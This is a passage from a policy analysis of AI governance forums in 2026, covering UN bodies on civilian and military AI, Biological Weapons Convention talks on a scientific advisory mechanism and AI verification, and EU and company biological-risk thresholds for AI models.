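Over the same weeks, negotiators scaled back what the Dialogue might lead to. The third revision provided for a General Assembly resolution on AI governance before the Compact's review. The fourth replaced this with a declaration, to be negotiated by governments and open to endorsement by others. The final text provides only for consultations on common understandings. Governments wary of UN rules on AI had reason to want both changes, but the drafts don't show who proposed what, so it is only a guess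 that the two changes were part of a bargain.

The UN already routinely separated civilian from military AI. According to Qatar Tribune's *United Nations adopts China-proposed resolution on closing gap in AI access*, the American and Chinese AI resolutions that the General Assembly adopted in 2024 both focused on civilian uses. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said at the time that his government broadly supported a separate resolution on military AI.

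### Where military AI went

The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), or resolution 79/239, covers military AI, which the Panel's mandate excludes. It applies to AI capabilities from early design to decommissioning and does not cover civilian AI. The Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024, eight months before creating the Panel. The resolution affirms that international law applies to military AI and asks the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the opportunities and dangers.

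That request focused on subjects other than lethal autonomous weapons because a group of government experts was already discussing those under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The General Assembly also has separate resolutions on autonomous weapons, one of which 163 states supported, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

Resolution 79/239 followed the REAIM summits, a series of meetings outside the UN on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. The Netherlands and South Korea started the series in The Hague in 2023, held a second summit in Seoul in 2024 and then sponsored the resolution. A smaller group of states acted first and a larger group followed, as with the regional bans on hazardous waste. But the resolution is much less demanding than a waste ban, and the main evidence that the summits influenced it is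 that the same two states sponsored both.

On 1 December 2025 the Assembly adopted a follow-up by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. According to the UN, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it. The follow-up provided for informal exchanges in Geneva. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes these as a three-day meeting in 2026, with a summary by the UN's disarmament office for that autumn's session. The United States had voted for the 2024 resolution. Although the follow-up provided for little more than talks, the US delegation objected that it could start the UN towards "a global governance regime" with central control over AI.

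A separate resolution, 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), covers AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which leaders receive warnings and give launch orders. The Assembly demanded that humans keep control and oversight of these systems for as long as nuclear weapons exist. It also urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies under which AI cannot initiate a decision to use the weapons. It adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, also on 1 December 2025.

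Every state with nuclear weapons either opposed the resolution or abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, 2026). Such General Assembly resolutions are not binding, so the demand has little force with the nuclear-armed states, the only governments that could comply.

Some of those governments nevertheless accept part of the principle. In November 2024 China and the United States jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and France and the United Kingdom have a similar policy. The UN text goes further, because it covers the whole command system as well as the final decision and calls for published doctrines. Governments that reject those additions would have had reason to withhold support in any forum, so their lack of support at the UN does not necessarily show that they preferred a smaller one.

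Resolution 80/23 also called on meetings of treaty parties to develop common understandings on human control. The 2026 Review Conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty was an obvious place to do this, and the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprinted the resolution's main paragraphs. But the conference ended in May without consensus, as Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports, so it produced no agreed understanding on AI. The Assembly had already placed the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which opened in September 2026.

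### A civilian model in a weapons programme

Governments can therefore discuss military AI in the narrow sense at several UN venues. It is less clear where they should raise concerns about a commercial model that could help a state's weapons scientists.

The Panel's first report, the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), left out military applications and autonomous weapons. For the same reason, it left out the misuse of chemical and biological technology "to the extent that they concern military domain". Misuse by non-state actors remained in scope. The Panel warned that advanced models might help such actors spread biological threats, but it listed their chemical and biological misuse among the subjects on which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. It wrote that studies show AI is lowering the expertise needed to make and use engineered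 agents, but that scientists still poorly understand how large the risk is and when it could lead to a deliberately caused pandemic.

The Panel's mandate thus covers the biological risk from a lone attacker who asks a commercial model for help, but not from an army laboratory that asks the same model. This distinction is hard to apply before a company releases a model, when nobody knows who will use it. Tests of whether a model gives dangerous biological advice also provide evidence about both kinds of user, although trained weapons scientists would gain less than a novice from basic instructions and perhaps more from help with advanced design.

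Both UN tracks could miss some cases. The Soviet Union ran much of its biological weapons programme through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. If a government used a commercial AI model in a similar programme today, the Panel could leave the work out as military, while diplomats discussing military AI under resolution 79/239 could regard the model as a civilian product. Defence contractors and intelligence agencies pose similar problems.

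Excluding military AI leaves a gap in evidence but not in law, because the BWC's ban applies whether or not a state calls the laboratory civilian. The BWC has no inspectors, so an outside assessment of how AI could help state programmes would be valuable to its members. The Panel's work on private attackers may well be useful to the BWC, and the exclusion has not made the BWC weaker than it would be without the Panel. But it has deprived the BWC of a possible source of information about states, the actors it mainly regulates.

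The Panel did not separate military from civilian uses in the same way when it assessed cyberattacks. Its report includes a long case study of AI models that find flaws in software. One model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On a test in which models must reproduce known flaws, the best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Military hackers could use this ability as readily as criminals, but the Panel still assessed it, as a capability of civilian models that both attackers and defenders can use.

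The Panel could probably have treated biology the same way. Resolution 79/325 excludes AI for military purposes, but a commercial model does not have a military purpose merely because an army might misuse it. Part of the gap therefore comes from the Panel's cautious reading of its mandate. That caution is understandable because the Panel is new and governments will soon discuss its future, especially on a subject as sensitive as biological weapons. The Panel's planned briefs include one on AI and the environment, which may help the climate regime, but it has not announced one on biological or nuclear risks.

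### The Geneva Dialogue

Governments discussed the report at the first Dialogue on 6–7 July 2026. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Tanner and colleagues report that participants sent more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first.

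The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas of emerging convergence that the Co-Chairs identified:

- AI has great promise for development, provided that governments weigh the risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
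- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN's universal membership makes it a suitable place to bring them together.

None of the four mentions biological weapons, pandemics, nuclear safety or climate, or the institutions responsible for them. The last heading comes closest, with a call for more "coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives", which probably refers to other AI forums. When the Panel listed venues that a UN platform could complement, it named AI summits, technical standards bodies, the network of government AI safety institutes and an industry group, but none of the older risk regimes.

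The governments had most wanted to discuss capacity-building, which probably explains this narrow focus better than the makeup of the joint secretariat that prepared the meeting. The secretariat may still have contributed. It consisted of the Secretary-General's office, the UN's digital technology office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, the education and science agency (UN, 2026), none of which works mainly on a disarmament, health or climate regime.

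Tanner and colleagues report that Secretary-General António Guterres still raised the excluded subjects in his opening speech, renewing his call for controls on autonomous weapons and urging that all AI data centres run on renewable energy by 2030. Neither proposal appears in the four areas of convergence. On this evidence, the Dialogue coexists with the older regimes but has not yet affected any of them.

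### Choosing among AI forums

Governments had many other places to discuss AI in 2026, and most of them had fewer members than the UN.

| Forum | Participants | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi (February) | Governments, companies and researchers | The latest in a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 |
| G7 summit, Évian (June) | Seven large economies, the EU, invited states and AI executives | Child safety, supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure |
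| Pax Silica (second summit in June) | 24 signatories, led by the United States | Supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (agreement signed in July) | 29 signatories, led by China | Cooperation on AI development; planned seat in Shanghai |
| US–China AI dialogue (September) | Two governments | Regular talks and a channel for AI incidents |
| White House accord (September) | The US president and six American companies | Voluntary internal controls and outside audits |

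Many AI forums do different jobs, so a long list of them is not in itself evidence of forum shopping. A US-China channel for AI incidents needs only those two governments, and the White House accord concerns what companies do internally. Ministers from the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a group linked to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), met in New Delhi to promote what GPAI (2026) calls human-centric AI, a goal quite different from arms control.

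The UN's split between civilian and military AI also looks mostly like ordinary division of labour. The Assembly's First Committee has handled disarmament for decades, and its resolution on military AI came before the one that created the Panel. China's early support for both tracks suggests that it did not see one as a way to avoid the other.

The United States provides the best evidence of a deliberate choice. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* quotes the American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, as calling the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian states might influence, and that it would support cooperation among like-minded countries.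 In June the United States brought together 34 other countries at the Pax Silica summit to sign a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

The case does not fit the usual model of forum shopping very well, although the United States gave its reason for avoiding one forum and then invested in another. The Panel cannot issue rules, so there were no unfavourable rules to escape. The United States also opposed the military resolutions, which suggests that it objects to UN authority over AI in general. Yet it sent a White House adviser to the Dialogue. Countries can also vote on a forum for quite different reasons. Ukraine, for example, abstained because one of the Panel's members is Russian.

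China's proposed organisation is closer to regime shifting, because it would add a new institution instead of choosing an existing one. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in 2025, and Tanner and colleagues see it as part of an effort to build an alternative structure for AI governance. But China still takes part in the UN process. It voted for the Panel, and two of the Panel's members are Chinese. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), the Chinese delegation called for limits on AI and close cooperation at the Security Council in September 2026, while the American delegation rejected global governance of the technology. It is still unknown whether the new organisation will change any rules.

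Russia opposed both military AI resolutions in the First Committee in November 2025, but a year later it sponsored a resolution on AI governance in the Second Committee, which deals with economic development. The text explicitly excludes military applications, as the Russian state outlet Sputnik reports in *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions according to Sputnik and 47 according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). China, India and Brazil were among the supporters, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026).

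One would expect this pattern if Russia wanted the UN to discuss other countries' AI companies but not Russia's own armed forces. The evidence is circumstantial, though, because Russia may have had specific objections to the military texts. Russia's opponents were also concerned about the forum. EconoTimes reports that Ireland, speaking for the EU, accused the sponsors of trying to influence the Compact's review before substantive talks had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand described their objections as mainly procedural. Mexico voted in favour but asked governments to respect the mandates of the Panel and the Dialogue. Russia denied that the text would create duplicate processes. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December 2026.

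None of the reported objections concerned the exclusion of military AI. Governments that disagree about most other aspects of the UN's role seem content with this exclusion, so the Compact's review is unlikely to widen the Panel's mandate. BWC members who want an assessment of how AI could help state weapons programmes will probably have to commission one themselves or find one outside the UN's AI bodies.

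## The Biological Weapons Convention negotiations and AI

BWC members have spent four years negotiating a scientific body that could assess how AI affects biological weapons, including weapons that governments might make. They have agreed on most of the text. The remaining disputes are mostly about money, trade and who can block a decision, and few have much to do with AI. But members decide by consensus, so any one of these disputes could keep the body from being created.

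### Why AI reached the convention

During the 1990s governments negotiated a protocol that would have given the BWC a way to check compliance. The talks stopped in 2001, when the United States refused to support the draft. Compliance is hard to check partly because the same equipment and processes can make a medicine or a weapon, so an observer cannot readily tell legitimate research from a covert programme (Fluegel 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). Some specialists now doubt that true verification is possible.

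Instead of undergoing inspections, members file yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, that describe their laboratories, vaccine plants, biodefence work and relevant laws. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) report in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that 60 of 189 members filed a declaration every year from 2020, while 53 filed none in that period and 35 had never filed one since the practice began in 1987.

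The BWC also has no standing body of scientists. Member states review the treaty at conferences held roughly every five years, whereas AI companies can release several generations of models in that time. The Ninth Review Conference, in 2022, set up a working group to strengthen the convention. The group's seven topics include verification, national laws and scientific developments. The conference also asked it to recommend two permanent mechanisms, one to review science and technology and another to support Article X, under which members help one another use biology for peaceful purposes.

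AI entered the talks mainly through the science topic. The working group's Chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, opened the August 2026 session by citing reports that AI had designed viruses not previously seen in nature, according to Richard Guthrie's daily accounts in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). He was probably referring to a study in *Science* by Samuel King and colleagues, summarised in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. King's team trained AI models on millions of natural genomes and used them to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked in laboratory tests, and a mixture of the new viruses quickly overcame bacteria that had become resistant to a natural one.

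These viruses do not infect people, and the experiment points towards a medical use. It does not show that AI can design a human pathogen, but it raises the question of how far off that is. BWC members have no scientific body of their own to ask.

These gaps do not justify dismissing the treaty. Guthrie argues that biological weapons did not spread over the past half-century in the way many commentators had feared, and that the BWC was a major reason. It is hard to know how much the treaty contributed, since governments may also have found the weapons unreliable.

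### How the advisory mechanism would work

The draft combines a large body open to all members with a small committee of experts. Delegates had settled most of its design by August 2026, though some of the appointment rules were still open. It would work roughly as follows:

1. Governments nominate experts, who serve in a personal capacity and declare any conflicts of interest.
2. The mechanism's chair consults governments and compiles a list of proposed committee members, which the Review Conference adopts as a package. This two-stage procedure was gaining support in February 2026.
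3. The large body, called the Review Group, discusses scientific developments relevant to the treaty.
4. The Reporting Committee, with up to 25 members, does the more focused technical work. Many delegations want its members to come from the Review Group.
5. Temporary working groups can take up particular subjects for a specified time.
6. The Review Group reports to the member states every year, and each Review Conference receives a compilation of the previous five years' reports.

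The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), describes a meeting in August at which specialists compared this design with other scientific bodies, including the advisory board of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). That board also has 25 members serving in a personal capacity, which suggests the design borrows from the OPCW's, though 25 is also a convenient size for a committee. The OPCW's scientists advise an organisation that can put technical advice to use because it has its own inspectors and laboratories, whereas the BWC's would advise governments that meet a few times a year and have only a tiny support unit.

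The experts' independence is another concern. In February delegates considered letting a government replace its own nominee when a seat fell vacant. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) notes that this would have made the experts look like government representatives. In August delegates agreed that the member states would meet informally to choose a replacement. They did not settle what should happen if an expert fails to declare a conflict of interest. Most delegations also wanted fair geographical and gender representation, and only the United States did not join a consensus on the wording.

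Delegates also disagreed about what the reports should contain. Some spoke of "substantive" reports and others of "factual" ones. Nobody clearly defined either term, but "substantive" seemed to mean conclusions and recommendations, and "factual" a summary of the different views. The choice matters a good deal for AI, because specialists disagree about how much current models help an attacker. If a report only listed opinions, each government could pick the one it liked, but a report that needed everyone's agreement might contain very little. The specialists at UNIDIR's meeting suggested a reasonable compromise, in which the experts reach conclusions and openly record any dissent.

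Timing is also a problem, because only a Review Conference can establish the mechanism, but the mechanism's chair would have to compile the list of experts before that conference meets. Guthrie therefore sees a strong case for a one-off arrangement to start the mechanism. Meyer has looked for ways to let the next conference, in 2027, put the decisions into effect immediately. If that conference only begins another process, the members might have to wait until the following one, in 2032.

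### Should AI be its first subject?

A 2024 exercise in Trieste tested the idea of a scientific mechanism, with AI as the subject. Such an exercise can help show whether experts can produce a useful assessment together, but it is a weaker guide to how governments would treat findings about their own laboratories or companies.

Cassidy Nelson, one of three specialists in UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations*, wants governments to make the combination of AI and the life sciences the mechanism's first broad theme. She argues that AI models change within weeks while diplomatic cycles take years, so members should not spend another year after creating the mechanism deciding what it should study. Even if the 2027 conference acted at once, a first report would probably not appear before 2028.

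Devoting the whole first cycle to AI could have drawbacks. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that efforts to strengthen the treaty must also cover threats to agriculture and materiel. Experts would probably also need information that AI companies have no duty to provide. Guthrie warns that the way governments pose a question can distort the advice they get. This is a particular risk if diplomats write the question years before the scientists meet. A temporary working group on AI might address most of these concerns, because it could start early and leave the main bodies free to look at other threats.

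Nelson also wants codes of conduct for biologists to cover AI engineers, many of whom have no biosecurity training. The draft already mentions the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines, voluntary principles for such codes that Chinese and American academics helped to develop. Nelson considers them excellent but aimed heavily at people who work in laboratories. She suggests similar codes for the training and release of AI models built for biology.

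Extending the guidelines may be difficult, because delegates cannot agree on how to mention the existing version. In August the United States proposed deleting the reference. Iran wanted the working group to "take note" of the guidelines instead of "acknowledge" them. China pointed out that an earlier draft had said "endorse" and refused to accept anything weaker than "acknowledge". The guidelines are voluntary whichever verb the delegates choose, so the dispute is probably more about China's association with them than about the standards they set for scientists.

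It is also unclear how the mechanism would relate to the UN AI Panel. CBW Events' reports from August record no discussion of the Panel, and UNIDIR does not name it among the bodies whose experience the specialists drew on. The mechanism and the Panel could both review the same studies of whether AI models help private attackers. Their work would overlap less on state weapons programmes, which the BWC exists to prevent but the Panel excludes as military.

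The Panel could save the BWC's experts some work by assessing what general-purpose models can do, leaving them to examine what those abilities mean for pathogens and for the ban. This would be an example of the knowledge route between institutions, but someone would have to carry the findings from one body to the other, and no arrangement for that seems to exist. The Panel's first term and the BWC mechanism may not overlap for long, since the Panel's first members serve until early 2029 and the mechanism cannot start before the 2027 conference. Some duplication during that time would be acceptable, because the evidence is so uncertain that a second opinion would be useful.

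### Nearly finished, but not agreed

The negotiations have gone well by one measure, the share of the draft report that delegates have agreed on. That share had reached about half by December 2025 and about 70% by 11 February 2026. It was 90.6% on the second day of the August session and 93.5% at the end of that week, although the 93.5% also counts text that delegates had accepted only in informal talks.

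These percentages count words, and the hardest disputes can take up only a few lines. Delegates also accept each paragraph provisionally, and can withdraw their acceptance if they do not later agree on the whole document. On the opening day in August, a delegation objected to the first paragraph that the informal talks had settled, and other settled paragraphs then drew objections too. Meyer asked what the point of sending delegates to informal talks was, and later sent everyone home early to consider whether they wanted to be serious.

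Several disputes remained open after the session:

- **Consensus.** Delegates disagree about whether the new bodies should themselves decide by consensus. If they do, one government could block an appointment or perhaps a report. Meyer kept this issue out of the main debate so that other work could continue.
- **The annual meeting.** Some delegations want the yearly meeting of member states to steer parts of the new system, while others would give this job to separate processes.
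- **Transfer controls.** Exporting countries want to decide for themselves whether a shipment could help someone make biological weapons. Importing countries want to be able to challenge a refusal. Delegates agreed on one paragraph about trade restrictions by recalling what earlier conferences had said, but part of it stayed open.
- **The trust fund.** The cooperation mechanism would depend on voluntary contributions. The Netherlands wants donors such as the EU, which is not a party to the BWC, to be able to contribute, and said it would probably not give money itself if the EU could not. The United States objected to text that would allow such donors, without clearly explaining why.

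These disputes can stop the scientific mechanism even though none of them is about AI. Delegates have written the scientific and cooperation mechanisms to mirror each other, because many developing countries care at least as much about cooperation as about scientific advice. A dispute over who may pay into a trust fund can therefore delay an assessment of AI-designed viruses.

AI could also worsen the dispute over transfers. Nelson proposes that the equipment members share under Article X should include cloud computing and secure access to AI models. She argues that this would help biologists in poorer countries without the risks of shipping hardware or publishing sensitive models. But a government that could not get advanced chips or model access might then bring its complaint to the BWC, which gives governments that restrict these exports a reason to resist the proposal.

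CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft. The United States also had several objections in the August disputes, and at one point it and Iran both asked for more time on the same proposal.

The working group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and the annual meeting of member states follows from 14 to 16 December. The group had used more than 50 working days before this session, and the outcome was still pending in early December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he remained optimistic but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Governments have often settled such talks in the last hours, but they have also run out of time, as they did on this draft in December 2025.

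### Talk of moving to another forum

Guthrie reports "murmurings" among individual delegates, not whole delegations, about using a different forum to strengthen controls on biological weapons. He considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans the use of these weapons in war, an obvious choice. Governments could use it as a basis for investigating alleged attacks and giving the investigators scientific advice. The Protocol also has no equivalent of Article X, so governments would not have to balance a scientific mechanism against a cooperation mechanism.

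This would be forum shopping, but for now it is only talk, and some of it may be meant to pressure the delegations holding up the BWC text.

The move would seriously weaken the governance of AI. The Geneva Protocol prohibits the use of biological weapons, whereas the BWC also prohibits their development and production. Most worries about AI concern those earlier stages, when someone might use a model to choose, alter or grow a pathogen. A scientific body under the Protocol could help investigators work out whether an outbreak was an attack, and AI might well assist them. But the body would have much less reason to study what AI could contribute to a weapon nobody had yet used. Developing countries would also lose the cooperation mechanism they had been promised in return for supporting the other measures.

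The old opponents would also still be involved after the move. The UN Secretary-General already has a mechanism for investigating alleged use of chemical and biological weapons. Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) reports that Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries called for a review of the mechanism's procedures in October 2026. The core procedures date from 1989–1990, so there is a fair case for updating them, but a review could also give governments a chance to restrict investigations. However, the General Assembly, which approved the procedures, can decide by majority vote, so a few governments could not block a decision there as they can in the BWC.

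In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, asked the UN Security Council for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, along with common testing standards and a system for reporting serious incidents (Hürriyet Daily News, *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules*, 2026). A new ban would add little for BWC members, since the treaty already prohibits such weapons however a state develops them. Testing standards and incident reports could add more, because the BWC has neither. The US representative opposed any global regulator, and Lewis, in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), dismisses calls for such an agreement as "disconnected from reality".

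### The American proposal for AI verification

The United States has made the best-known proposal for using AI within the BWC. On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The proposal was a considerable surprise because the United States had ended the protocol talks in 2001.

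The passage was also short, taking less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a sceptical account by a writer with 29 years' experience of BWC meetings. The White House and the State Department published no plan to go with it.

Russia welcomed the idea within two days. Antonov reported for Reuters that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, called it brilliant and said it would be good to formalise it internationally. TASS, the Russian state news agency, also reported his condition that the initiative must be documented. Russia risked little by praising the idea at this stage, because there was no text that could oblige it to do anything.

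In October the United States took the proposal to the General Assembly's First Committee and encouraged other governments to join, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. The United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), written for the same committee, predicted that AI would increase confidence in arms control agreements. It also rejected all attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. A government can consistently offer AI as a tool for checking a treaty and refuse international rules on AI itself. But other governments would have to trust the tool, and they would probably want some say over the model, its data and how people used its results, which would be a form of international governance even if it applied to only one system.

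Specialists disagreed over how to respond. Fluegel thought the technical objections were sound but that BWC members should treat the speech as a political opportunity. He suggested that they offer the administration roles for American AI in reporting and cooperation, and warned that the opportunity was already closing. Annett, Giordano and Melley (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, were more enthusiastic, calling the proposal a significant milestone. Lentzos (2025), in *Statement on Biological Weapons*, written for the First Committee, saw an opportunity to modernise the treaty but also a responsibility to reinforce confidence and cooperation in doing so.

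The BWC meetings of December 2025 were the natural place for the United States to give details of its proposal, but it submitted no working paper on it. The American mission had briefed several governments beforehand, and on 15 December the United States held a lunchtime event outside the formal meeting. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as the first question for discussion. The main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control. Officials of that rank seldom attend BWC meetings, so his presence suggested some interest from Washington.

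DiNanno said that AI could help governments fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect attacks and screen orders for synthetic DNA. According to The Trench, he mentioned verification again only in his final paragraph and did not connect it to AI. The other American speakers hardly discussed verification and sidestepped an audience member's questions about how to test such a system. Russia, which had praised the idea in September, blocked the formal meeting's agenda that day, so the members could not have taken up a detailed proposal anyway.

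Little seems to have followed in 2026, and no American working paper or pilot project has become public. In May the U.S. Department of State (2026) invited bids to develop safeguards against the misuse of AI models in chemistry and biology. This is useful work on a related problem, but safeguards on a model do not check whether a government is obeying a treaty. The administration may also lack the staff to do more. UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of the previous presidency and now relies on a few people.

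The BWC's own draft provides for a further working group on compliance and verification, which could consider legally binding measures. By the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on almost all the subjects it might discuss. This group would be the obvious place to examine an AI verification system, but in August the United States questioned the reference to legally binding measures. The US initiative has drawn attention to verification but has not yet made any BWC duty stricter or given other members new information.

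### What AI could do for reporting and compliance

Smith and colleagues' study for SIPRI is a good test of the American claims because it separates administrative jobs from judgements about compliance. Smith and colleagues are fairly optimistic about using AI for the administrative jobs. A BWC declaration draws on records from health, science, farming and defence ministries, often in different formats. An AI model could extract the relevant facts, compare them with last year's declaration, flag contradictions and draft a table for an official to check. Customs and financial authorities already use AI for similar work, and South Korea has used it to help classify nuclear exports. As of March 2026, nobody had used AI for BWC reporting.

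AI tools that help prepare declarations could increase participation because, as Smith and colleagues report, governments fail to file them more often for lack of staff than from political resistance. If so, reducing the work involved should bring in more declarations and more information, though how much more is uncertain. The countries with the fewest officials also tend to have the least computing power and the worst digital records, so they might need outside help before they could use the tools. Officials may also come to know less about the facts they submit when a model assembles them.

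Even a complete declaration contains only what a government chooses to reveal. AI could detect that a laboratory listed last year is missing from this year's form, but it could not find a laboratory that no one ever declared from the forms alone.

To find one, it would have to search other material, such as scientific papers, satellite images, trade records and genetic databases. Smith and colleagues consider this possible in theory but largely untested in biology. The data are incomplete and easy to misread, and peaceful research often looks the same as prohibited work.

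Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hypothetical system examines 10,000 laboratories, five of which do prohibited work. It correctly flags four of the five and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

- Correct alarms: 4
- False alarms: 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100
- Share of alarms that are correct: 4 ÷ 104 ≈ 4%

Such a system would be very accurate, but about 96 of every 100 laboratories it flagged would still be innocent. It could help inspectors by narrowing 10,000 sites to 104. But the BWC has no inspectors and no agreed way for a government to contest an alarm. Smith and colleagues warn that AI could therefore deepen disagreements between members. A government accused by an American system could easily dismiss the result as political, and there would be no neutral body to settle the dispute.

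Researchers can at least measure AI's error rates before anyone depends on it. Nelson proposes a digital exercise in which BWC members would use AI to search public information and trade data for simulated violations. Teams at VERTIC, a London research group, and King's College London have already tried something related without AI, according to UNIDIR. They took the IAEA's method of mapping the routes a state could take to a nuclear weapon and applied it to imaginary biological programmes. They then checked which signs of each programme the existing declarations would reveal, and found important gaps. Researchers in Hamburg are testing whether AI can detect when someone has replaced the bacteria in an industrial process with a strain that makes a harmful agent, while letting the manufacturer keep other details secret. That work is at an early stage, and international inspectors could use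 it only in plants that the host government had agreed to let them enter.

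## Biological risk limits in AI company policies and AI law

While BWC members negotiated over their scientific body, AI companies and the European Union began to limit the help a model may give someone who wants to make a biological weapon. These limits already apply to commercial models. They depend on how much a model adds to what its users could do without it, whereas the BWC's prohibition depends on the purpose for which someone develops or keeps a biological agent.

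### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts special duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models. In 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that gives those companies one way to meet the duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still obey the Act.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, one part of the code, names four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The CBRN entry covers attacks and accidents. It includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the harm they could do, at any stage from designing a weapon to using it. The entry gives no measure of "significantly", so each company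 has to define the word in a way it can test.

To do this, a company defines tiers of risk based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that its model has not reached. It then tests the model and decides, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must add safeguards, restrict the model or withhold it, and then assess it again. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the company has to repeat the process until every risk it has identified is acceptable.

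The company therefore makes the first decision, and the EU's AI Office supervises. The office receives an unredacted copy of the company's risk framework within five business days of its approval, and a report on each model before it goes on the market. To use these documents well, the office needs staff who can tell a sound test from a weak one. When the code came out, the independent experts who led the drafting warned that the office had too few such staff, and wanted its safety unit to grow to 100 people.

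The code's scope is narrow. Its drafters assumed it would cover only 5 to 15 companies, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The code would probably not cover a model trained only on genomes, like those that King's team used to design bacteriophages, because such a model is not general-purpose.

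### Where the companies draw their lines

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI companies, each have two biological thresholds, a lower one for known weapons and a higher one mainly for new ones. OpenAI's thresholds are in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company still called its foundation in May 2026. Anthropic's are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic labels them CB-1 and CB-2 in its system cards, the safety reports it issues with new models.

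| Threshold | What the model can do | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI "High" | Gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Security controls, and safeguards against misuse before release | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal safety group; a board committee oversees |
| OpenAI "Critical" | Enables an expert to develop "a highly dangerous novel threat vector", or makes a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | Development stops until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | As above |
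| Anthropic CB-1 | Can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and deploy weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Filters on dangerous requests, vetted access for some users, and security controls | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and a separate trust learn of the decision |
| Anthropic CB-2 | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to novel weapons as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Protections at least as strong, over a wider range of uses; advice to policymakers | As above |

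OpenAI and Anthropic both measure a model's help against a fixed past baseline. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's CB-2 threshold uses a world with only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline stops a company from excusing a dangerous model by pointing out that last year's models were nearly as dangerous. Anthropic does allow itself a version of that argument by comparing the risk from its own models with the risk from competitors' models. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must also approve the decision.

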